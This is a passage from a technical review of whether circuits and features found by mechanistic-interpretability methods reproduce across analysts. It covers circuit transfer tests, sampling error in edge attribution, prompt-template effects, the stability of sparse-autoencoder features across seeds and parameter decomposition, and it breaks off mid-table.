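Source-level evaluation also makes circuits look more alike than they are. Two circuits with the same source components but different edges become identical in this test, because it restores all the edges on which they differ. A good score can therefore support a claim about which components matter, but it provides little evidence about the connections between them. The faithfulness test of the original IOI circuit was similarly lenient, since Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads and left all connections among the remaining heads active.

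### Swapping internal states between bands

Circuits could transfer well even if the network represents rare and common words differently. To check, the team used interchange interventions on the full network. They took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt, inserted it into the model's run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so in at least 94% of cases in every model above 70M parameters. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

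This shows that the network stores the answer in a format common to all bands. It is weaker evidence that the network computes the answer the same way, because the best layers come late (layer 11 of 12 in the 160M model and layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model), and the network may already have found the target by then.

### A task with two real mechanisms

Failing to find specialisation is informative only if the tests can detect it. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, using a cue at the start of each prompt to indicate which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks.

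The same pipeline separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and accuracy fell to 58% when a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, compared with 50% for guessing between the two answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

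The control shows that the test can detect some differences between mechanisms, but the two rules were about as different as possible. So it does not show whether the pipeline would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a pretrained model, and the team acknowledges that it does not cover competing mechanisms that arise naturally.

### The same pattern in subject-verb agreement

The team then repeated the main analyses on a grammatical task. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The design again produced 75 circuits. For the main comparison, the team used the three frequency bands it could match for word length.

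Overlap between bands ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, about the same as overlap within a band. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and the majority core recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410M model showed a statistically reliable advantage on the home band, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common to rare words than from rare to common. This fits the explanation that the asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size. The replication did not include interchange interventions, source-level evaluation or a second discovery method.

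### What the experiments could have missed

The transfer test on the copying task has an 80% chance of detecting a home advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could easily miss a smaller one. This estimate may be optimistic because it treats the comparisons as independent, although many share circuits and prompts.

ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit would keep it at both, and transfer would look better than it should. In a follow-up check, the team found slight but statistically reliable differences between bands in the positions where shared edges mattered. They did not look inside components, where a head might send different features along the same edge for rare and common words. All the circuits come from one model family and two simple tasks.

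Circuits found with EAP-IG also did not consistently perform better in their home condition, where their advantage was at most 4.6 points. But when the team limited them to the size of the ACDC circuits, they kept only 2% to 15% of the network's accuracy in the four larger models. The finding that circuits from different prompt sets are interchangeable therefore does not extend to every circuit of the same size that another method might produce.

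### What a second party should test

*Certified Circuits* presents variation in edges between equivalent examples as a core limitation of current methods. If Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, much of this variation is harmless, and requiring edges to match within a set tolerance would reject many good replications. The replicating team should test transfer and the stable core instead.

To test transfer, each party would run both circuits on both sets of prompts at edge level and compare the accuracies using a margin fixed in advance. The prompts need not differ in word frequency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) runs similar tests across variants of a task, including versions of IOI that differ in complexity. The parties would also have to limit circuit size, because the complete network would pass any transfer test.

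To find the core, each analyst would repeat the extraction and keep the edges that recur. The team recommends at least three extractions, keeping edges found in at least two, and five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more. The two analysts' cores should then overlap more than their individual circuits do. The team did not test this across independent analysts, because every core in the study came from the same pipeline and settings.

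A transfer test also cannot distinguish one mechanism described twice from two mechanisms that do the same job. Heads A and B, for example, would pass the test. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to remove one circuit and see whether the other still works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a correct finding of equivalence does not explain what the circuits compute.

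The single-mechanism view would lose support if a circuit worked on its own condition but failed on another by more than the agreed margin, at edge level and under several kinds of ablation. The losses on rare words in the two largest models come close to this, unless circuit size fully explains them. The view would also lose support if two independent analysts found stable cores that barely overlapped.

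The view would also be weaker if shared edges carried different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on IOI by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates while keeping its general role. Two analysts could then report identical edges and still miss a difference in how the network handles their prompts.

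## The view that the disagreement is sampling error that can be reduced

Two analysts may also report different circuits because each used a limited sample of prompts, much as two polls of the same electorate give different results. If so, larger samples and less noisy scores should make their circuits more similar until they agree within a set tolerance. Méloux and colleagues set out the statistics behind this view in their ICML 2026 paper, although they do not claim that sampling error explains all the disagreement.

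### How small errors change a circuit

An edge's patching score, $s_e(x,x')$, depends on both the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$. An analyst who wants a circuit for the whole task needs the population mean, the average effect over every pair of prompts that the task could produce:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_e(x,x')\,].$$

The analyst estimates it from a dataset of $n$ pairs:

$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i,x'_i).$$

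A selection rule then turns the estimates into a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

The estimate typically misses the population mean by about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, its standard error, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the edge's effect across prompt pairs. Suppose edges P and Q compete for the last place in a 200-edge circuit. Their mean effects are 0.052 and 0.050, and each has a standard deviation of 0.025. With 100 prompt pairs, each standard error is 0.0025, which is larger than the 0.002 gap between the means. One analyst might measure 0.053 for P and 0.049 for Q and keep P, while another measures 0.050 for P and 0.051 for Q and keeps Q.

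If the errors are independent and roughly normal, Q ranks higher in about 29% of samples. Reducing that to 5% takes about 850 prompts, and halving the gap between the edges would quadruple the number of prompts needed.

Replacing one edge in a circuit of 200 leaves the overlap at 199/201, or 0.99, and replacing 30 lowers it to 170/230, or 0.74. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing just one lowers it to 6/8, or 0.75.

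### How much circuits changed under resampling

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a 2024 model with about a billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1317 to the year 13" should continue with a number above 17.

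The team repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets from the same broader distribution, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, with the circuit error in brackets.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
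| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |
| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | – |

Under the bootstrap, the average overlap is 0.56, and only one combination reaches the team's suggested minimum of 0.8. That combination, EAP-IG on agreement in GPT-2 small, is a weak success because its circuit had a single edge. The low figures for IOI in the Llama models are also hard to interpret. Those circuits differ from the full network on about two thirds of inputs, so their low overlap does not show that two good explanations disagree.

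The indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small is more informative. The circuit on the original data had 20 edges, so an overlap of 0.67 means that about four of them changed between runs.

Circuits overlapped more on new datasets and paraphrases, with averages of 0.79 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. However, the paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task. On the five combinations with all three measurements, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The circuit error for IOI in Llama also falls from 66% with the bootstrap to 15% on new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the datasets may have differed in other ways.

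Seth and colleagues conclude the opposite about the same family of methods, describing EAP and two of its variants as highly stable across data resamples. Both groups could be right about their own settings, since overlap depends heavily on the number of prompts and the circuit size.

Larger samples cannot remove some of the variation in the ICML experiments. In one test, the team replaced the corrupted prompts with random noise added to the token embeddings. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the amplitude of the noise, and their overlap varied most at about 0.2. Each amplitude defines a different $\mu_e$, so analysts who choose different amplitudes are estimating different quantities.

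Changing the method had a similar effect. On IOI in Llama-Instruct, the team compared EAP-IG with a variant that averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted prompts. The variant's nine-edge circuit shared one edge with the six-edge reference circuit, an overlap of 0.07, although both had a circuit error of 69%. Mahale tested many more combinations of such choices.

### Real variation and approximation error

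To find out how much noise the gradient methods add, Méloux and colleagues also computed exact effects by patching every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, for IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean when computed exactly, but often exceeded the mean when estimated with EAP.

Exact effects vary because an edge can matter more on some prompts than on others. A better approximation cannot remove this variation, but a larger sample averages it out. EAP roughly doubles the standard deviation relative to the mean, so the analyst needs about four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Separating P from Q would then take about 3,400 prompts instead of 850.

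An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the scores on individual prompts are noisy. If the standard deviation of the scores equals their mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is small enough to identify the most important edges, but not to rank edges with almost the same effect.

Approximations can also introduce bias, which larger samples do not remove. With unlimited prompts, two analysts using EAP would agree on each edge's average EAP score, even where it differs from the edge's exact average effect. Méloux and colleagues did not repeat the bootstrap with exact effects, so their study does not show how stable circuits would be without gradient approximations.

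Exact measurement alone may not be enough to remove the disagreement. ACDC tests each deletion directly, yet Bayat Makou and colleagues found that its circuits often differed in many edges even within one word-frequency band. However, ACDC's deletions depend on one another, so its errors may grow in ways they would not in a simple ranking.

### Larger samples and stricter selection

If the disagreement is sampling error, circuits should converge as the dataset grows. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a direct test of this on two networks that process images. Circuits became steadily more stable with more examples, but in both networks, most edges that start at attention heads appeared in fewer than half of the repeated searches.

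Analysts can also reduce disagreement by fixing the size of the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, compares circuits across three random seeds. For IOI, the median overlap was 0.53, but a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's edges also belonged to the larger one. These figures would result if one circuit were about 1.7 times the size of the other. Analysts would then mostly agree about which edges matter but disagree about how many to include.

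Another option is to discard edges with uncertain scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) ran EAP-IG on ten samples of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small for their workshop paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They found that 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score helped the behaviour in some samples and hindered it in others. Their filter computes an interval for each edge's score from ten bootstrap runs and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

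On validation data, the filter improved the circuits' scores for recovering behaviour in all six combinations of model and task, but worsened their match to the full network's behaviour in four. The team did not measure whether filtered circuits from different samples overlap more.

The interval also appears too narrow. The spread of average scores across bootstrap runs already estimates the standard error, but the formula divides it by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, the interval is about a third of its proper width. Running more bootstraps on the same prompts would shrink it further without adding any information.

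*Certified Circuits* takes a different approach to the same sensitivity and offers a formal guarantee.

### A better way to score edges

EAP-IG averages the gradient over $K$ small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, then multiplies the result by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step. If $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to it, the two scores are

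$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Wu and colleagues give an example with two edges that contribute separately to the output. Over three equal stretches of the path, the first edge's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while its gradient is 1, then 0, then 1, so it adds 2/3 to the output. The second edge's activation rises by 1 in each stretch with a gradient of 1/3, so it adds 1. EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order because it scores the first edge at 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, and the second at 1. CEAP scores each edge at its true contribution.

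The team proves that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The residual stream is such a sum, but later components transform it in more complicated ways, so the proof does not cover a whole transformer. It also does not directly address variation between samples. The team says better scoring likely explains the greater stability in its experiments.

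Those experiments used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on IOI, agreement and Greater-Than. For each task, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more, but were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues plot the results as curves for individual templates and give no average gain, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement CEAP removes.

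### Unstable scores on individual prompts

Faithfulness can also vary widely between prompts, even for a circuit that does well on average. Wu and colleagues argue that this sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. They measure how much the metric changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, and define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit}}{\text{change in the full network}}\right|.$$

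Suppose the metric changes by 0.50 in the full network and by 0.45 in the circuit. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by the full network's change gives an unfaithfulness of 0.1. On another prompt, the changes are 0.01 and 0.06. The gap is again 0.05, but the unfaithfulness is 5 because the denominator is much smaller.

The team found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In one agreement template, a single prompt scored as high as 20 while most scored close to zero, even though each prompt had its own circuit. The highest scores generally came from prompts on which the full network changed very little, but the raw difference between the circuit and the full network was usually larger on the other prompts.

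The team also found that when the full network's change is small, the total score is spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. Two parties who set a tolerance for individual prompts should therefore use the plain gap, or at least exclude prompts on which the network barely responds.

### Prompts that activate different circuits

Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared every pair. The circuits formed two groups that matched the sentence templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Ordinary sampling error would not produce this split between rephrasings, since it affects prompts from the same template as much as prompts from different ones.

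Circuits from different templates can even have opposite effects. The team took a 712-edge circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full network gave the expected verb form a lead of 0.12 in probability, while the circuit gave it a deficit of 0.22. The team chose this single example as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

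Differences between templates can look like sampling error when an analyst averages an edge's effect over prompts from more than one template. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.10 on one template and none on another, and the cut-off for including it in the circuit is 0.045. In an even mixture, the average effect is 0.05, so the edge is included. But about 14% of random samples of 100 prompts from that mixture contain 44 or fewer from the first template, which puts the average below the cut-off and excludes the edge. Fixing each template's share in advance would prevent this. However, a second analyst who set the first template's share at 30% would get an average of 0.03 and exclude the edge, however many prompts she used.

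*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because people can phrase the task in countless ways. The abstract listed by ICML says finding one is impossible, while the preprint says it may be challenging. The experiments support only the weaker claim, because they cover a limited set of templates and cannot rule out that new templates would fall into existing groups.

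In small code models studied by Wu and colleagues, circuits from different templates remained distinct even when training had set most of the weights to zero. On the task of closing a quotation with the right mark, these circuits overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model with the closest performance. On a task about Python's "else" and "elif", both figures were 0.39. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between different tasks.

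Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also found related groups in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that does not average over prompts. They start from a head that attends from one token to another and remove the contributions of earlier components, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. This method requires no corrupted prompts, and it records which direction in the residual stream each component uses to influence the head.

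On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into clearly separate groups by name order, and the exact wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more. An analyst who balanced name order but ignored wording would therefore control for the main source of difference in GPT-2 small but miss it in Pythia-160M.

One Name Mover Head appeared in both GPT-2 groups, and Franco and colleagues could describe the signals it received. When the answer was the second name in the sentence, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer was the first name, the Name Mover Head relied on broader cues about sentence structure. The team regards these labels as suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them.

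### Grouping prompts before the search

If some prompts use different circuits, analysts should separate them before averaging. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, first shows why faithfulness cannot reveal that a dataset mixes such prompts. It combines addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must state what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition.

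A circuit found using an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, matching or exceeding the separate circuits' scores on their own tasks. About 15% of its edges were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the entity-binding circuit. An analyst who saw only the mixed dataset would have had a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

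The team then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people. It used 600 prompts to find each circuit and counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded what bootstrap resampling could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither. The 93 pairs with at least one failure are hard to attribute to sampling error. These results are compatible with the good transfer that Bayat Makou's team found, since that team changed how common the words were but kept the structure of the prompts the same.

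The team grouped prompts without using each prompt's variant label. They scored every edge on each prompt, recorded which edges carried 99% of the total score, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns. They then ran the usual circuit search on each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely matched the variants. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

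Clustering was less successful at producing circuits with distinct behaviour. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly explained different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a boundary in two pairs. For the remaining 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The team also had to set the number of variants by hand, because automatic selection created too many groups in these smaller datasets.

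Grouping moves part of the reproducibility problem to an earlier step, since two analysts can now disagree about the groups. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to find such sets yet. Franco and colleagues propose summarising a group by reporting the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. None of the three teams tested whether independent analysts would arrive at the same groups.

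### What more prompts cannot settle

If edges P and Q had exactly equal mean effects but their effects varied from prompt to prompt, a larger sample would make both estimates more precise, yet each edge would still have the larger estimate about half the time. With heads A and B, two analysts who both prune in index order would keep the same head, even though the other would have worked equally well.

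With a fixed specification, the search usually converges on one circuit as the dataset grows. Two analysts who share that specification should then agree, but their circuit need not be the only good one, as the XOR network showed. Méloux and colleagues draw the same distinction. The instability they measure is consistent with non-identifiability but could also come from limited samples or poor approximations. In GPT-2 small, the distribution of overlaps between circuits sometimes had several separate peaks, which could mean that the search was switching between alternative circuits or that a few borderline edges were entering and leaving the same circuit.

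Analysts could separate these explanations by repeating the search on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts while holding the mix of templates fixed. If the overlap keeps rising towards 1, sampling error was the main cause. If it levels off well below 1, more prompts are unlikely to help. Even an overlap of 1 would not rule out a second circuit, so the analysts would also need to search for one at the largest sample size, penalizing reused edges as Chen's team did.

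## The view that the network has been divided into the wrong parts

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. These are units of the architecture, but a network may spread one computation over several heads and use each head for several computations. Two analysts who describe a circuit as a list of heads would then be dividing the mechanism arbitrarily, and small differences in method could change which heads each of them includes. On this view, circuits would reproduce if analysts described them in the right units.

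There is some evidence that attention heads are the wrong unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, divided a small language model's attention layers without regard to the boundaries between heads. The resulting parts had specialised roles but typically spanned several heads. Single neurons have a similar problem, since some respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

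However, any new unit has to be reproducible too. If two analysts divide the same network into different parts, their circuits will differ even if they search in the same way. Someone who proposes a unit may have proved that the division is unique, measured how closely repeated divisions agree, or simply assumed that the division is reproducible.

### A matrix with no preferred axes

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Its simplest possible part is a rank-one matrix $UV^\top$, which measures how far the input points along one direction, $V$, and writes that amount along another direction, $U$. Now take the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. For any angle $\theta$, it is the sum of two rank-one parts:

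$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=uu^\top+vv^\top,\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}-\sin\theta\\ \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\theta=0$, one part passes on the first number and the other passes on the second. At $\theta=45^\circ$, one part passes on the average of the two numbers and the other passes on each number's difference from that average. The two parts add up to the same matrix at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

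This is local ambiguity, where an analyst can change the decomposition slightly, here by turning the axes a little, without making it any worse. In the case of heads A and B, the two answers are far apart and nothing in between works. Two analysts who chose different angles could still agree by reporting the whole plane as one part of rank two. This would not help an analyst who found only head A and has no reason to suspect that B exists.

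An added criterion can sometimes determine the axes. Suppose that in every input to the identity matrix, one of the two numbers is zero. At $\theta=0$, each input uses only one part, while at most other angles each input uses both. An analyst who prefers decompositions with few active parts per input will choose the original axes. But if the inputs point in all directions, nearly every input uses both parts at every angle, so the criterion doesn't determine the axes.

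Local ambiguity also makes decompositions hard to compare. Researchers usually match parts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In 64 dimensions, one can choose two sets of perpendicular axes so that every axis in one set has a similarity of 0.125, ignoring sign, with every axis in the other. A part-by-part comparison would show almost no match, even though both sets describe the identity matrix perfectly.

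### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its parts from data. It is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations at one point in the model, and it rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,a_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activity, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. In the TopK version, the SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero. A random seed determines the SAE's initial weights. If the features belong to the network, the choice of seed should not change them.

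Paulo and Belrose (2025), in the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their seed. Each feature has one vector for reading activations and another for writing them. For each kind of vector, Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

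Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds. In a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would be active.

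These figures imply a limit on how similar two circuits can be. Suppose two analysts each train an SAE and report a circuit of 100 features. If 42 of the features in each circuit have a counterpart in the other, the overlap is 42/158, or 0.27. An overlap of 0.8 would require about 89 shared features. The overlap would be higher than this estimate if circuits mainly used the more reproducible features.

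Training SAEs from the same seed hides how much their features depend on the seed. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from one seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE may have several narrower features where a smaller one has a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that SAE features are not canonical units, which would form a unique and complete set and could not be divided further. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the features changed with dictionary size and could be merged across dictionaries. Two analysts would therefore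 have to agree on the size as well as the seed, and neither is a property of the network.

### Whether the unstable features are only rotated

Gerasimov and colleagues asked how much of this instability is local ambiguity. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10%, the unstable group, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text still left about 8% in the unstable group.

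The unstable features mattered less to the network. They were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing many of them barely changed the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Circuit findings may therefore be less affected by the instability, because a search for important features should mostly select stable ones. But the team did not search for circuits, and a behaviour that depends on spelling or punctuation could be an exception.

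The team tested whether the unstable features from different runs occupied a common region. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run and measured how well these accounted for the unstable features of another. The directions accounted for the second run's features almost as well as for those of the first. The comparison with the first run is important because the region covers roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random region of that size would already capture about 60% of an average feature's squared length.

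A test on synthetic data made the explanation more plausible. The team generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it differently, just as one can divide the identity matrix along different axes. The team says the test shows one way instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

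### The case for consistent features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as a basic requirement for SAEs. Without it, they say, other teams cannot easily replicate feature explanations and circuits, and analysts have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also helps when a developer trains an SAE on private data, because outsiders who cannot inspect the data can still ask whether the same features emerged in every run.

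Their measure finds the best one-to-one pairing of features between two dictionaries and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language model activations. The seemingly much worse results of Paulo and Belrose don't necessarily conflict with this, because the two measures can give different numbers for the same dictionaries. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 threshold.

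Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. It requires that:

- every activation vector is an exact combination of at most $k$ features;
- no two different combinations of at most $k$ features give the same vector;
- the data include a particular set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features.

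In their synthetic test, with 16 features and $k=3$, the last condition requires 940,800 examples. The team used 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so the condition is stricter than necessary in practice. For dictionaries like those Gerasimov's team trained, with 16,384 features and $k=64$, it requires more than $10^{360}$ examples. Those SAEs also left about 11% of the activation variance unexplained, so they fail the first condition too. The uniqueness proof therefore applies only to idealised SAEs, and uniqueness in real ones has to be measured.

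In the synthetic test, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE, which penalises feature activity, scored 0.63. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-2. With about the same number of active features, 81% of the standard SAE's features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. But the standard SAE explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%), so an analyst who wants reproducible features may have to accept a less accurate description of the network.

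Combining runs can reduce this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs first, and two analysts with separate pools would still need to compare their results.

Other evaluation scores cannot replace a check on whether SAE features recur across seeds. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score highly. Shi and colleagues cite a related finding that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers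 report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations.

### Dividing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weight matrices into parts that add up to the actual network, whereas an SAE describes the network's activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, $W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

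The method also trains a small auxiliary network to predict a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each part $c$ and input $x$. This is the part's causal importance, and a value of 0 means that removing the part, wholly or partly, should not affect the output. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}+\beta_3\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

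1. The first loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.
2. The second multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, then measures how far the output moves from the original. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. The third does the same in one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
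4. The last penalises high importance, so that each input uses as few parts as possible.

The last loss is the added criterion that can determine the axes, and it works when different inputs use different directions. In one toy network that represents five input features in two dimensions, the method found one part per feature, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true directions.

The team then inserted a 2×2 identity matrix in the middle of that network. The method divided the matrix into two parts that were active on almost every input. Because all five features pass through the matrix, the method could not use fewer parts per input, and nothing determined which axes it should divide the matrix along. The team proposes treating parts that are always active together as a single component of higher rank. This removes the ambiguity if two analysts would group the parts in the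 same way.

Even the number of parts can depend on the method. In another toy network, an earlier version of parameter decomposition divided an output matrix into 100 components, one for each input feature. The 2025 method found 50 parts that seem to form a single component. The team says it did not know in advance which answer was right, and attributes the earlier result to a poorly chosen setting. But raising $\beta_3$ too far also made the newer method split the matrix into roughly one part per feature.

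### Seed stability in a language model

The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, replaces the random ablations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, so a decomposition that only happens to give the right outputs is less likely to pass.

The team ran VPD with five seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged the similarities of these pairs. They did the same for transcoders, which are separately trained models that imitate MLP layers using many sparsely active features.

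| Parts compared | Average best similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing vectors ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading vectors ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
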